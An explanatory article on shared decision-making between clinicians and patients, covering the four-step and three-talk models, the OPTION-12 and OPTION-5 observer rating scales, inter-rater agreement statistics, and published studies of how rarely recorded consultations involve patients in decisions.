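# How often patients share in medical decisions, and how to measure whether people decide with AI advice or only agree to it

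## What shared decision-making is, and the three ways to measure it

In shared decision-making, a clinician and a patient compare the options and choose between them together, using the medical evidence and what matters to the patient. Medical ethicists began to argue for it in the 1970s, and several governments now promote it. Researchers measure how often it happens by scoring recordings of consultations, asking the patient afterwards, or asking the clinician afterwards. The main difficulty is telling a patient who has decided from one who has only agreed, since both say yes. Researchers face the same difficulty when they study people who take advice from AI systems.

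### One tumour, three consultations

Bresser (2026), in *Shared decision-making in renal cell carcinoma*, describes Mr de Vries, a 72-year-old man whose doctors found a small kidney tumour while scanning him for unrelated complaints. They could surgically remove part of the kidney, destroy the tumour with heat or cold (ablation), or monitor it. Surgery is the most certain to get rid of the tumour but carries the risks of an operation. Monitoring spares him the operation, but nobody can be sure how the tumour will behave.

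Suppose the urologist thinks surgery is best and simply books it. The urologist may well be right about the medicine, but has also decided how much operative risk this man would accept for the sake of certainty, which is not a medical question.

Now suppose the urologist says, "I'd recommend taking it out, are you happy with that?", explains the risks of the operation, and Mr de Vries says yes. His consent may be valid, but he has not compared surgery with any other option and may not know that he had one. This is endorsement, which means saying yes to a recommendation without having weighed it against the alternatives.

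When the urologist and Mr de Vries decide together, the urologist tells him that there are three reasonable options, explains each, and asks what worries him most. He says he dreads living with an untreated cancer far more than having an operation, so they choose surgery.

All three consultations end in the same operation, and in the last two Mr de Vries says yes and signs the consent form. Their outcomes would differ only if his preferences were different. If he had feared the operation more than the waiting, the consultation about his worries would probably have ended in surveillance, while the one with only a recommendation would still have ended in surgery unless he had spoken up without being asked.

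Agreement is therefore a weak test of whether a patient decided. *Shared decision making in the medical encounter* (Charles, Gafni and Whelan, 1997), which did much to define the field, nevertheless counts a *decision* as shared if both parties accept the treatment, even if one of them would have preferred another. It treats whether the *process* was shared as a separate question. By this test, the man who merely endorsed surgery took part in a shared decision, even though the process was not shared. Researchers mostly try to measure the process.

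The idea is older. Veatch (1972), in *Models for Ethical Medicine in a Revolutionary Age*, rejected both the doctor as priest and the doctor as plumber, who carries out repairs with no questions asked. He proposed a kind of contract with "a real sharing of decision-making". The President's Commission's *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report to the US president and Congress on informed consent, described ethically valid consent as a process of shared decision-making and contrasted it with reciting a form.

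### The four steps

The most practical definition is a list of things that have to happen. Stiggelbout, Pieterse and De Haes (2015), in *Shared decision making*, distinguish four steps:

1. The clinician tells the patient that there is a decision to make and that the patient's opinion is important.
2. The clinician explains the options, with the pros and cons of each.
3. Clinician and patient discuss the patient's preferences, and the clinician supports the patient in thinking them through.
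4. They discuss whether the patient wishes to make the decision. Then they make it or defer it, and arrange the follow-up.

*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) gives a second widely used description, meant to be easy for busy clinicians to remember. It divides the conversation into team talk, option talk and decision talk, with a sample phrase for each. Team talk ("Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best") covers step 1 and adds an offer of support and a question about the patient's goals. Option talk is step 2, where the alternatives are compared along with their harms and benefits. Decision talk ("Tell me what matters most to you for this decision") covers steps 3 and 4.

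The two schemes differ in when they ask about goals. Elwyn and colleagues do so at the start, before anyone compares options, while Stiggelbout and colleagues include it in step 3. Step 1 is also easy to leave out. When Elwyn's group circulated a draft of their new model, one commentator objected that it no longer made the essential point that there is a decision to be made, and the group restored that point as an explicit task.

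The steps don't have to come in order either. When clinicians were shown two drawings of the three-talk model, a small majority of those who stated a preference chose the less linear one. A clinician interviewed for *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations* described option talk and decision talk as the same process in practice. Anyone who scores a consultation has to allow for steps that overlap. For example, a urologist who asks about Mr de Vries's fears while describing the operation is doing steps 2 and 3 at once.

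The steps should produce what Elwyn and colleagues call an informed preference. Mr de Vries may arrive wanting his tumour removed because he assumes that is what is done with tumours, then think differently once he hears that monitoring it is a reasonable option. Asking him what he wants when he arrives would record only his first preference.

Montori, Ruissen and colleagues (2022) consider this view too narrow. In *Problem‐based shared decision making*, they treat weighing alternatives as only one of four forms of shared decision-making, alongside negotiating conflicting issues, solving problems, and developing what they call existential insight. A checklist built around comparing options works well for a decision about a small kidney tumour, but probably less well when a patient with diabetes and a doctor are trying to fit injections around night shifts.

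### When there is a choice to share

Shared decision-making is mainly for *preference-sensitive* decisions, those with more than one reasonable option, where the best one depends on what the person values. One example is the choice between haemodialysis in hospital three times a week and peritoneal dialysis at home every night. The right choice differs for someone who hates hospitals and someone who does not want medical equipment in the bedroom, even if their kidneys are in the same state. If only one treatment is realistic, the doctor can explain it and the patient can accept or refuse, but there are no options to compare. Bresser would also use shared decision-making for decisions with a large impact, decisions where the evidence is uncertain, and treatments that work only if the patient is committed to carrying them out.

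The patient's say has limits even here. The President's Commission held that patients may refuse treatment based on their own values but may not insist on services outside acceptable practice. Mr de Vries can choose among three courses because all three are medically defensible.

*Choice awareness* is the patient's knowledge that there is a decision to make and that their view counts in it. *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* (Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues, 2021) explains that clinicians may have to create this awareness deliberately, because patients often expect the doctor to know the best option. A patient with that expectation hears a list of treatments as background to the doctor's recommendation. Bresser cites an observational study in which clinicians did nothing to foster choice awareness in 47% of encounters. Without it, the later steps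 are much less useful, because patients who don't know that their fears matter to the choice have little reason to mention them.

### Handing over the final choice

The four-step account does not require the patient to make the final decision. Bresser argues that it does not matter whether the patient or the clinician decides, as long as the first three steps were done properly and their results inform the choice. By then the clinician knows what the patient cares about, so either of them should arrive at an option that fits. Elwyn and colleagues also allow for the clinician to decide, because people may well want to know their options without taking full responsibility for choosing. Veatch had already argued that once the patient's values set the framework, the patient need not take part in every trivial decision.

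Clinicians are not always sure whether a decision was shared. In Cancer World's *To treat or not to treat*, a doctor describes a patient, Mr C, for whom it was medically reasonable either to continue or to stop adjuvant treatment (treatment that follows the main one, to lower the risk of a relapse). Mr C chose not to share in the decision, so the doctor made it, then wondered whether the process might still count as shared decision-making. On the four-step account, that depends on what had happened before Mr C left the decision to the doctor. If he knew that both options were open, understood how they differed and had talked about what mattered to him, he shared in the decision. If he deferred at the very start, the doctor could only guess at his values.

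A clinician who decides on the patient's behalf may misread the patient's values. Step 4 partly addresses this, because in Bresser's version it includes saying aloud what the decision is and why this option suits the patient. Mr de Vries can then object if the urologist has misunderstood him. Bresser notes that in practice clinicians often leave this part implicit.

This complicates measurement. A listener can easily tell from a recording who stated the final choice, but on this account, that reveals little about whether the decision was shared.

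### What an observer can know

Researchers measure shared decision-making from the viewpoint of an outside observer, the patient or the clinician. For observer-rated measures, trained raters listen to, watch or read a consultation and score it. The most common of these measures, OPTION, rates how far the clinician involves the patient. Observers can tell whether the urologist mentioned surveillance, and they can apply one standard to hundreds of consultations. They cannot know what Mr de Vries read at home, discussed with his family, or thought while he nodded. Elwyn and colleagues point out that the steps of shared decision-making often need several visits, sometimes with different professionals, so a recording of one visit may capture only part of the process, which matters when interpreting the low scores that observers usually give.

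Observers also have to agree with one another. *Inter-rater agreement* is how closely two raters score the same material. For yes-or-no judgements the usual statistic is kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80 of 100 recordings about whether the doctor said there was a choice, and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. For scores on a scale, researchers report a correlation or an intraclass correlation (ICC). If one rater always gives 20 points more than the other, the correlation is still perfect, but an ICC for absolute agreement is lower.

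Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making*, reviewed 29 studies that used OPTION. Usually two raters scored each consultation independently, then averaged their scores or agreed on one, but few studies reported a kappa, which measures agreement between raters. Without it, readers cannot tell how much of a score reflects the consultation and how much reflects the rater. Even raters who agree perfectly about a recording can both be unaware of a conversation that took place the week before.

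### What the patient and the clinician can know

A patient-reported measure is a score from a questionnaire, such as the three-question CollaboRATE, that the patient fills in after the consultation. Only the patient knows whether the explanation made sense and whether they felt able to disagree. But patients cannot report on an option that nobody mentioned, and they may not notice being steered.

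Pieterse and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 684 people, about half of them patients and the rest members of the public. Each watched a video of an actor playing a doctor who presents two treatments, and imagined being the patient. In some versions, chosen at random, the doctor also mentioned having very good experiences with one of the treatments. On a scale from 0 (the treatment the doctor favoured) to 10 (the other), the average preference was 5.3 without that remark and 4.7 with it. Viewers' sense of how much room they would have in the decision was nearly the same without the remark (5.1 out of 7) as with it (5.0), a difference well within chance. How much people said a doctor's preference would influence them did not predict which treatment they preferred.

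The shift was small, and watching an actor is different from having the disease. But the remark changed what people wanted without changing how involved they felt, which suggests that questionnaires about involvement may miss this kind of influence. The result doesn't show that doctors should withhold their opinions. Four in five viewers said they would welcome the influence, and Pieterse and colleagues think a recommendation fits shared decision-making if it does not come too early and takes account of what the patient has said.

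Patient questionnaires are also prone to a *ceiling effect*, in which answers cluster at the top of the scale, so good and very good decision-sharing get similar scores. If 90 out of 100 patients already give their doctor full marks, the average can hardly rise, even if a training course makes the doctor much better at sharing decisions.

Clinicians can fill in a questionnaire too, such as SDM-Q-Doc, the clinician's version of a nine-item patient form. They know things that patients and observers can't see, such as which options they ruled out before the patient came in, and why. It is harder for them to judge whether the patient understood. Bresser notes that many clinicians believe they share decisions routinely, while observers find key steps missing. Some of that gap may arise because clinicians define shared decision-making differently. Pieterse and colleagues cite a survey of 112 Dutch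 trauma surgeons in which a third defined it in ways clearly at odds with the current consensus. Some described ordinary informed consent, and others thought patients must make the final decision on their own. A surgeon who equates shared decision-making with informed consent could honestly report a shared decision whenever Mr de Vries said yes.

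## How observers score a recorded consultation

Raters need rules for scoring what the urologist and Mr de Vries said. One set of rules, OPTION (short for "observing patient involvement"), has a twelve-item and a five-item version.

### The twelve behaviours of OPTION-12

The *OPTION Rater Manual* (Elwyn, Edwards and colleagues, 2005) lists twelve things a clinician can do to involve a patient. The rater scores each one 0 if the clinician does not do it, 1 for a minimal attempt, 2 for a minimum level of skill, 3 for a good standard and 4 for a very high standard.

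| | What the clinician does | What is enough for a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points out a problem that needs a decision | Draws the patient's attention to it |
| 2 | Says there is more than one way to deal with it | Conveys that the options are valid and deserve a closer look |
| 3 | Finds out how the patient likes to get information | Asks |
| 4 | Lists the options, which can include doing nothing | Names them as distinct possibilities |
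| 5 | Explains the pros and cons | Gives details for the options, not just for one |
| 6 | Explores what the patient expected to happen | Asks explicitly, with some skill |
| 7 | Explores the patient's fears about treatment | Asks explicitly |
| 8 | Checks that the patient has understood | Asks whether they have |
| 9 | Gives the patient chances to ask questions | "Do you have any questions?" |
| 10 | Finds out how involved the patient wants to be | Asks what role they would like |
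| 11 | Signals that it is time to decide or to defer | Says so clearly |
| 12 | Signals that they should review the decision later | Suggests another visit to reconsider it |

On the second item, a urologist who mentions in passing that some people leave these tumours alone would probably score 1. Saying that surgery, ablation and monitoring are all valid and worth considering properly earns a 2. Also explaining that each has pros and cons raises the score to 3. For a 4, the urologist would also explain why there is a choice, for instance because doctors are unsure which option is best.

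The highest possible sum is 12 × 4 = 48. As Barr, O'Malley and colleagues (2015), in *The psychometric properties of Observer OPTION5*, describe, researchers rescale the sum to run from 0 to 100:

OPTION-12 score = (sum of the twelve items / 48) × 100

One point on one item is therefore worth about 2 points out of 100.

All the items are about the clinician. Elwyn and colleagues found it difficult to design a scale that assessed both people. They also argued that patients are unlikely to take part unless the professional, who has more power, gives them the opportunity. If Mr de Vries arrives well prepared and compares the three options aloud, this adds little to the urologist's score, although a rater can give the urologist credit for helping him feel free to ask questions.

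The score does not depend on who makes the final choice either. Item 11 covers whether the clinician signals that it is time to decide, and the manual explicitly excludes who then takes control. This fits the four-step account.

Many consultations cover more than one problem, so raters agree on an *index problem*, the one on which the clinician involved the patient most, and score that. An OPTION-12 score is therefore meant to describe the clinician's best effort in a visit, which makes low scores harder to dismiss.

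### Fourteen conversations about lung cancer screening

Lung cancer screening is a yearly low-dose CT scan for people who have smoked heavily. It lowers the risk of dying from lung cancer, but most of the nodules it finds are benign, and some people without cancer undergo invasive follow-up procedures. It can also lead to treatment for a cancer that would never have caused the patient problems (overdiagnosis). The US Preventive Services Task Force, which has recommended screening since 2013, wants doctors and patients to discuss these benefits and harms thoroughly before screening begins.

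Two raters used OPTION-12 to score transcripts of 14 American conversations about starting screening, from visits between April 2014 and March 2018. In one, the doctor proposed a scan to a former smoker in his late sixties because of his smoking history, and mentioned that insurers had begun to pay for it. The man said okay, and the doctor replied, "I'll just get that set up and we'll move on." The conversation scored 0 on all twelve items, even though the man had agreed to the scan.

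Another conversation did better. The doctor told a former smoker in his early sixties about the recommendation for people with his history and added, "You can decide." After explaining that doctors can now do something about lung cancer if they find it early, the doctor asked, "Are you interested in getting that done?" He was. The raters gave 2 points each for drawing attention to a decision (item 1) and for saying that there was more than one way to go (item 2). They gave 1 point each for listing options (item 4), for finding out how involved he wanted to be (item 10) and for signalling that it was time to decide (item 11). The other seven items got nothing:

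(2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 48 × 100 = 7 / 48 × 100 ≈ 15

The doctor told the man that the choice was his, which many patients are not told, but gave him no reason to turn the scan down, so item 5, on pros and cons, scored 0. The total also depends heavily on the rater. The manual reserves a 2 on item 2 for clinicians who convey that the options need more thought, and a stricter rater might have given this doctor a 1. If that rater had also given a 1 on item 1, the total would have been 10 instead of 15.

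The highest score among the 14 conversations was 17. In that conversation, a lung specialist told a woman who still smoked that low-dose scans were promising, suggested she have one, and asked whether she agreed.

The average score was 6, and scores ranged from 0 to 17. For eight of the twelve behaviours, no conversation scored 2 or higher, and nobody explored any patient's expectations or fears. All the doctors recommended screening. None adequately explained false positives or their consequences, and none mentioned overdiagnosis. The raters also found no sign of a *decision aid*, which is a leaflet, video, website or card that sets out the options with their benefits and harms and helps the patient weigh them. Doctors and patients discussed screening for an average of 59 seconds, in visits that averaged 13 minutes. The longest discussion took 2 minutes and 19 seconds.

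The sample is very small, with 14 conversations involving only ten doctors, all in private office-based practice, and all the patients were white. If one conversation in ten in practices like these included a proper explanation of the harms, a random sample of 14 would contain none about 23% of the time (0.9^14 ≈ 0.23). These conversations also came from a keyword search of a large transcript database, so they weren't a random sample. They are good evidence that some doctors introduce screening in under a minute without mentioning harms, but much weaker evidence of how many do.

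The average of 6 may also be lower than the usual OPTION-12 scoring would have given. Thirteen of the 14 patients had come for follow-up of an existing condition, but the raters scored only the talk about screening. If a doctor had carefully shared a decision about the patient's inhaler earlier in the visit, that would have counted towards the score under the usual rule about index problems.

Still, these doctors had more reason than most to share the decision. Since February 2015, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has covered a first screening scan only after a shared decision-making visit. The original rule required a decision aid and a documented discussion of benefits and harms, including overdiagnosis, false positives and radiation. Seven of the 14 patients had Medicare, and none of their conversations met those criteria. Some of these conversations may have taken place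 before the rule took effect. Nobody knows whether the patients went on to have the scan or whether Medicare paid for it.

CMS's *Lung Cancer Screening with Low Dose Computed Tomography (LDCT)* (2022), the current coverage rule from the agency that runs Medicare, still requires a documented visit with at least one decision aid before the first scan. It no longer lists the harms to discuss, but it does require counselling on the importance of coming back every year, which is a little awkward when the patient is supposed to be deciding whether to start. According to Noridian's *NCD 210.14 Reconsideration* (2022), a notice to healthcare providers, CMS also dropped the condition that a physician or similar practitioner must provide the counselling. A recording of the doctor alone could therefore miss the counselling.

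Shared decision-making looks somewhat more common in patient charts than in these recordings. AuntMinnie's *How often does shared decision-making occur for lung screening?*, a trade press article, describes research led from Duke University that found it in electronic records more often than earlier work had, though the researchers called the rate "suboptimal". Clinicians reported doing it more often than they documented it. But a chart note is weaker evidence than a recording, because a doctor could have written "shared decision-making done" after any of the 14 recorded conversations.

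### The five items of OPTION-5

By 2013 some of the developers of OPTION-12 were dissatisfied with it. In *Using a 'talk' model of shared decision making*, Elwyn, Tsulukidze and colleagues (2013) concluded that the scale paid too little attention to finding out patients' preferences and acting on them, and that some of its items were not specific to shared decision-making. They proposed a shorter scale that left out items describing behaviours that raters seldom saw, and items that did not fit the core idea. The new scale was also meant to be less work, because raters using OPTION-12 had to keep in mind twelve behaviours that could occur in any order.

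The five items of OPTION-5, in the current version by Elwyn, Grande and Barr (2018), in *Observer OPTION5 Manual*, are:

1. The clinician points out or confirms that there are options, or that there is a decision to make.
2. The clinician assures the patient of support in getting informed and thinking the options over.
3. The clinician gives information about the options, or checks that the patient understands them.
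4. The clinician draws out the patient's preferences about those options.
5. The clinician makes an effort to build these preferences into the decision.

Each item again gets 0 to 4, now running from no effort through minimal, moderate and skilled to exemplary effort. The maximum is 20:

OPTION-5 score = (sum of the five items / 20) × 100

A single point is worth 5 out of 100, more than twice as much as in OPTION-12.

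Four of the old items have no counterpart in the new list: asking how the patient likes to receive information, inviting questions, asking what role the patient wants, and planning to review the decision. Clinicians rarely did the first and third anyway. But asking about the patient's role is part of the last of the four steps of shared decision-making, and a urologist who finds out whether Mr de Vries wants to make the decision himself may get no specific credit for it on OPTION-5.

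The new manual has sample phrases for each level, and those for item 5 come close to distinguishing deciding from endorsing. A clinician who says "I think you are happy with option A; let's do that" only assumes that the patient agrees, but still earns a 1 for minimal effort. Adding "Did I get that right?" gives the patient a chance to say no and raises the score to 2.

By these standards, the screening conversation that scored 15 might get a 0 on the second item, because the doctor didn't help the patient think it over, and a 1 on each of the others. The total would be 4 out of 20, or 20 out of 100.

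OPTION-5 also takes more account of the patient's initiative. After trying out the first version, Barr and colleagues revised the items so that clinicians can earn points for supporting a patient who takes the lead. If Mr de Vries says he has read about monitoring and wants to compare it with surgery, the urologist gets credit for following up on this.

### The same recordings on both scales

Barr and colleagues used OPTION-5 to rescore 311 recordings that other raters had already scored with OPTION-12. The recordings came from two trials of decision aids. One aid was for emergency patients with chest pain who might stay for observation and a stress test, and the other was for women considering osteoporosis drugs. Partway through the osteoporosis trial, the researchers added a calculator that estimates fracture risk, so the patients in that trial form two groups.

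| Average score | OPTION-12 | OPTION-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, usual care | 7 | 9.8 |
| Chest pain, decision aid | 26.6 | 45.0 |
| Osteoporosis before the calculator, usual care | 26.9 | 27.5 |
| Osteoporosis before the calculator, decision aid | 49.9 | 39.4 |
| Osteoporosis after the calculator, usual care | 42.6 | 26.5 |
| Osteoporosis after the calculator, decision aid | 57.4 | 43.3 |

Both versions give higher scores when clinicians use a decision aid, as they should if they measure involvement. But their scores agree only moderately (the correlation is 0.61), and neither consistently gives higher scores than the other. OPTION-5 scores were 18 points higher with the chest pain decision aid but 16 points lower in the last usual-care group.

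Barr and colleagues suggest two reasons. The chest pain conversations lasted only three to five minutes, which is probably too short for twelve behaviours but long enough for five. In the longer osteoporosis visits, clinicians could collect OPTION-12 points for behaviours that OPTION-5 leaves out, such as inviting questions, which is one of those that raters see most often. The change of raters may also explain some of the gap. There is no simple way to convert one score into the other, so a reader who sees "45 out of 100" needs to know which version it came from.

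### How raters learn the scale, and what they listen to

Raters learn mostly by scoring the same recordings and discussing the differences. The two raters in Barr and colleagues' study already knew OPTION-12. They read the OPTION-5 manual, scored five recordings independently, discussed their scores, scored five more, and settled the remaining disagreements with a member of the research team. They then scored all 311 recordings over eight months. Nobody checked during that time whether the way they scored was changing, and Barr and colleagues recommend refresher training for future projects.

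The procedure in the 2018 manual is more formal. One rater marks where each decision in a consultation begins and ends, so that both raters score the same stretch of talk. They practise on five consultations and calculate their ICC. Unless it is above 0.6, they compare notes and try again before going on. When a decision takes several recorded visits with the same clinician, raters can use the highest score on each item across those visits. This partly solves the problem that one recording may show only part of the process.

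Even the recording of a single visit is often incomplete. Only 45 of the 110 osteoporosis recordings in Barr and colleagues' study captured the whole visit. The others either stopped after the discussion of treatment or contained only that discussion.

Raters use video, audio or written transcripts. Bresser, whose thesis includes a review of 174 studies with either scale, found no significant difference in scores between the three. One would expect transcripts to score lower, because they omit things that raters count under the OPTION-12 manual, such as a pause that invites a question or a doctor's reaction to a worried look. Bresser's comparison is rather rough, since it sets studies that used transcripts against other studies that used video, with different doctors and decisions, so it can rule out a very large effect at most.

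### How closely raters agree

In *The OPTION scale* (2005), Elwyn, Hutchings and colleagues had two trained raters use OPTION-12 to score 186 consultations by 21 general practitioners. The ICC for the total score was 0.77, and the raters agreed less on single items. Elwyn and colleagues considered this good enough to judge a practitioner on the average of about five to ten consultations, but a score for a single consultation is much less reliable.

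The figures for OPTION-5 are often a little lower. Barr and colleagues found an ICC of 0.66 when the two raters had to give the same score, and 0.70 when they only had to put the consultations in the same order. The first figure is lower because one rater scored 9 points higher on average. In *Psychometric properties of the German version of Observer OPTION5*, the ICC for the total score was 0.82 across 79 consultations. The average score was only 12, which may have helped, because Barr and colleagues found that raters agree best when scores are close to 0, and it is easier to agree that something didn't happen than to agree on how well it was done.

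Agreement also varies between the items. Barr and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as partial agreement. It was highest for giving information about the options (0.64) and lowest for assuring the patient of support (0.21). The low figure looks worse than it is. The raters agreed 82.3% of the time on that item, but clinicians did so little of it that chance alone would have produced 77.6%:

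kappa = (0.823 − 0.776) / (1 − 0.776) ≈ 0.21

The raters did find the item unclear, though, and asked for better wording.

Items 1 and 5 matter most for telling a patient who decides from one who merely endorses. Item 1 covers whether the patient learned that there was a decision to make, and item 5 covers whether the patient's preferences went into it. Raters agree less on these items than on the information about options, with a kappa of 0.54 for item 1 and 0.37 for item 5. In the German version, item 1 had the lowest ICC of the five, at 0.45, but item 5 did much better, at 0.73. Item 1 is hard to score because raters must interpret whether a remark like "if you want to do that, I can make it available" tells a patient that he has a choice, whereas they can easily recognize when a doctor explains side effects.

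Not every study uses a second rater. In Bresser's review, 70% of the OPTION-12 studies reported at least two raters, and another 20% had a second rater for some of the consultations. For the OPTION-5 studies, the figures were 62% and 28%. About a third of the studies in the review reported no measure of agreement between raters.

### Why there is no pass mark

Neither scale has an accepted score that separates adequate from inadequate involvement. Bresser found only two studies that proposed such a cut-off for OPTION-12.

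Some researchers use 50 as the pass mark, probably because a clinician who scores 2 on every OPTION-12 item, the minimum skill level, gets 24 out of 48, or 50 on a 100-point scale. Scoring 2 on every OPTION-5 item also gives 50, although a 2 there means "moderate effort". A natural way to read a 50 is that the clinician did everything on the list, but none of it especially well. Most consultations would fail by that standard, since the average scores in Bresser's review are about 25 for OPTION-12 and 32 for OPTION-5 where nobody had tried to raise them.

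But a total of 50 does not guarantee that reading, because a clinician can also reach it on OPTION-12 with top scores on six behaviours and zeros on the other six, which could include discussing the pros and cons. Raters also disagree most around the middle of the scale. Two raters differ by 9 points on average, so whether a consultation near 50 passes could easily depend on who scored it.

Scores also depend on the wording of the answer scale. When Elwyn and colleagues replaced the original answer scale of OPTION-12 with the current one, which grades how far the clinician shows each behaviour, the same consultations received lower scores. More doctors would therefore have fallen below a pass mark set for the original scale.

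A cut-off would need evidence that something changes for patients above it, for instance that they understand their options better or more often get the treatment that suits their values. Bresser notes that it is still unclear whether OPTION scores correspond to patients' experience or the quality of their decisions. The right amount of involvement also varies with the situation. Bresser suggests looking for a modest "signal" score that would show at least a reasonable attempt, and paying more attention to single items than to totals. A doctor can't tell from the screening conversation's total of 15 what to do differently next time, but it is fairly clear from a 0 on the item for pros and cons.

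## What recorded consultations show

### 3,552 decisions on tape

In 1993, researchers taped office visits in Colorado and Oregon to study whether the way doctors talk to patients is related to malpractice claims. Braddock, Edwards and colleagues later used these tapes to study how much doctors and patients say about each decision (*Informed Decision Making in Outpatient Practice*, 1999). They analysed 1,057 visits to 59 primary care doctors and 65 surgeons and found 3,552 decisions, ranging from follow-up appointments to operations.

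OPTION did not exist yet. Four coders listened for seven elements of an informed decision and noted which ones came up, rather than grading the doctor's skill. An element counted if either the doctor or the patient mentioned it, even briefly.

More complex decisions required more elements. For a basic decision, such as a routine blood test, the doctor and patient had to discuss what the decision was and either the patient's role in it or the patient's preference. An intermediate decision, such as a new drug, also required the alternatives, their pros and cons, and a check that the patient had understood. A complex decision, such as an operation or a PSA test (a blood test that screens for prostate cancer), required all seven elements.

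| Percentage of decisions in which it came up | Basic (1,857) | Intermediate (1,478) | Complex (217) | All (3,552) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the decision is about | 66.1 | 75.4 | 83.9 | 71 |
| The patient's preference | 17.8 | 24.1 | 27.2 | 21 |
| Alternatives | 5.5 | 15.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 |
| Pros and cons | 2.3 | 12 | 26.3 | 7.8 |
| The patient's role in deciding | 5 | 5.2 | 18.4 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainties | 1.1 | 6 | 16.6 | 4.1 |
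| Whether the patient understands | 0.9 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| **Everything required for that category** | **17.2** | **0** | **0.5** | **9.0** |

Only 9.0% of decisions were complete, and all but one of those were basic. Doctors talked more about complex decisions than basic ones, but alternatives came up in fewer than a third of the complex ones.

Under an all-or-nothing standard, a surgeon who covers six of the seven elements fails just like one who covers none. Braddock and colleagues therefore also applied the requirements for a basic decision to every decision. A doctor can meet this most lenient standard by explaining that the patient's blood pressure is too high and adding, "Let's increase the dose of your atenolol. Does that sound OK?" A patient who says yes has only endorsed the increase, because the doctor mentioned no alternative. The share of complete decisions rose to 20.4% overall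 and 38.2% for complex decisions, so about four in five decisions fell short even of a standard that endorsement can meet.

Doctors who explained a decision also rarely asked what the patient wanted. In about 68 of the 1,478 intermediate decisions, doctor and patient discussed what the decision was, the alternatives, and the pros and cons. When Braddock and colleagues dropped the requirement to check the patient's understanding, they counted 0.3% of intermediate decisions, or four or five, as complete. So in more than 60 of the 68, the patient heard a fair explanation, but nobody brought up the patient's role or preference.

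The coders agreed only modestly. A second coder listened to a tenth of the tapes, and kappa ranged from 0.61 for what the decision was about down to 0.28 for the patient's understanding and 0.19 for uncertainties. The last two elements rarely came up, which lowers kappa, and leaving them out made almost no difference to the results. The kappa of 0.44 for whether the doctor and patient had made a decision is a bigger problem, because other coders might have counted quite different decisions. Still, it is hard to see how disagreements of this size could have turned a majority of complete decisions into 9%.

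The tapes are more than 30 years old, and 94% of the doctors were men. The original researchers chose the doctors so that half had faced at least two malpractice claims. A doctor who has known a patient for years may also need to say less. Braddock and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found no significant link between how complete a discussion was and how long the doctor and patient had known each other.

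### The pooled scores

Most researchers since then have used OPTION. Couët, Desroches and colleagues (2015), in *Assessments of the extent to which health-care providers involve patients in decision making*, reviewed 33 studies and found an average score of 23 out of 100 where nobody had tried to promote shared decision-making. Bresser's review, which *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* has accepted for publication, covers 174 studies and almost 20,000 consultations. Without an intervention, the average was 25.1 on OPTION-12 and 31.8 on OPTION-5.

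Only about 10,400 of the consultations went into those two averages. The others took place after an intervention or came from studies that did not report enough figures to pool. Bresser also included the studies from the earlier review, so 23 and 25 are similar partly because they draw on some of the same data.

A score of 25 on OPTION-12 is 12 of the 48 possible points, which a clinician would get by making a minimal attempt at each of the twelve behaviours. An average of 31.8 on OPTION-5 is a little over 6 of 20 points, or about 1.3 per item, which is closer to minimal than to moderate effort.

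General practitioners score lower. Ubbink and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of doctors without training in shared decision-making, and the median score was 16. The study averages ranged from 1.5 to 57.2, with all but one below 30. The lung cancer screening conversations averaged 6, which is low even for general practice but not far outside the usual range.

The gap of almost 7 points between OPTION-12 and OPTION-5 does not mean that clinicians scored with OPTION-5 shared more decisions. They were mostly different clinicians, and only four studies in Bresser's review used both scales. OPTION-12 also gives 8 of its 48 points for two items that OPTION-5 leaves out, asking patients how they like to receive information and how involved they want to be. Clinicians hardly ever earn these points. One who gets a 0 on both items and a 2 on each of the other ten scores 42 out of 100 on OPTION-12, whereas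 a 2 on every OPTION-5 item gives 50.

OPTION-5 did not consistently give higher scores in the recordings that Barr and colleagues rescored. Bresser concludes that it systematically does, which may be true across studies.

### How much the studies differ

The study averages differ far more than chance can explain. The usual measure of this is I², the share of the variation between study results that reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error:

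I² = variance between true study averages / (variance between true study averages + sampling variance)

In Bresser's review, I² is above 99% for both scales and stays there when any single study is left out, so no single outlier explains it. But I² does not measure how many points apart the studies are. With many consultations in each study, even small real differences between studies produce a high I².

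The confidence interval gives a rough idea of how many points separate the averages in different settings. For OPTION-12, it runs from 22.1 to 28.2, which implies a standard error of about 1.56. The pooled average combines 76 groups of consultations, so the standard deviation of their true averages must be roughly 1.56 × √76 ≈ 14 points. The same calculation for OPTION-5 gives about 17. If the averages follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of settings would have an average OPTION-12 score between 11 and 39, so the pooled average is a poor guide to the score in a particular clinic.

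Bresser compared several kinds of study to see where the differences come from:

| Average score without an intervention | OPTION-12 | OPTION-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 20.7 | 20.3 |
| Secondary care (hospitals and specialists) | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Europe | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| North America | 28.5 | 28.7 |
| Respiratory conditions | 20.4 | 65.6 |

Secondary care scores higher on both scales, although few OPTION-5 studies come from primary care. Bresser argues that this is because specialists more often discuss decisions with explicit trade-offs, like the one about Mr de Vries's tumour, while a general practitioner may have to deal with several problems in a short visit. On this view, part of the gap reflects the decisions themselves rather than how willing each group of doctors is to share them.

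The order of the continents reverses between the two scales, and the difference on each scale could be due to chance. Scores for respiratory conditions are among the lowest on OPTION-12 but the highest on OPTION-5. A few unusual studies probably determine the average for each condition, since lung specialists are unlikely to be both unusually bad and unusually good at sharing decisions.

Scores also vary within neurology. Its average OPTION-12 score, 47.8, is the highest of any condition, but the average in *Decision-Making in Multiple Sclerosis Consultations in Italy* was only 29.6. Patients therefore cannot conclude from Bresser's averages that neurologists will involve them more than other specialists will.

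Scores also vary between doctors who do similar work. *Clinicians’ Involvement of Patients in Decision Making*, a comparison of public and private practice in Peru, reports OPTION-12 scores from 2.1 to 31.3, with an average of 14.3. The differences between individual physicians were larger than chance would explain, but the gap between public (12.3) and private practice (16.5) could have been due to chance.

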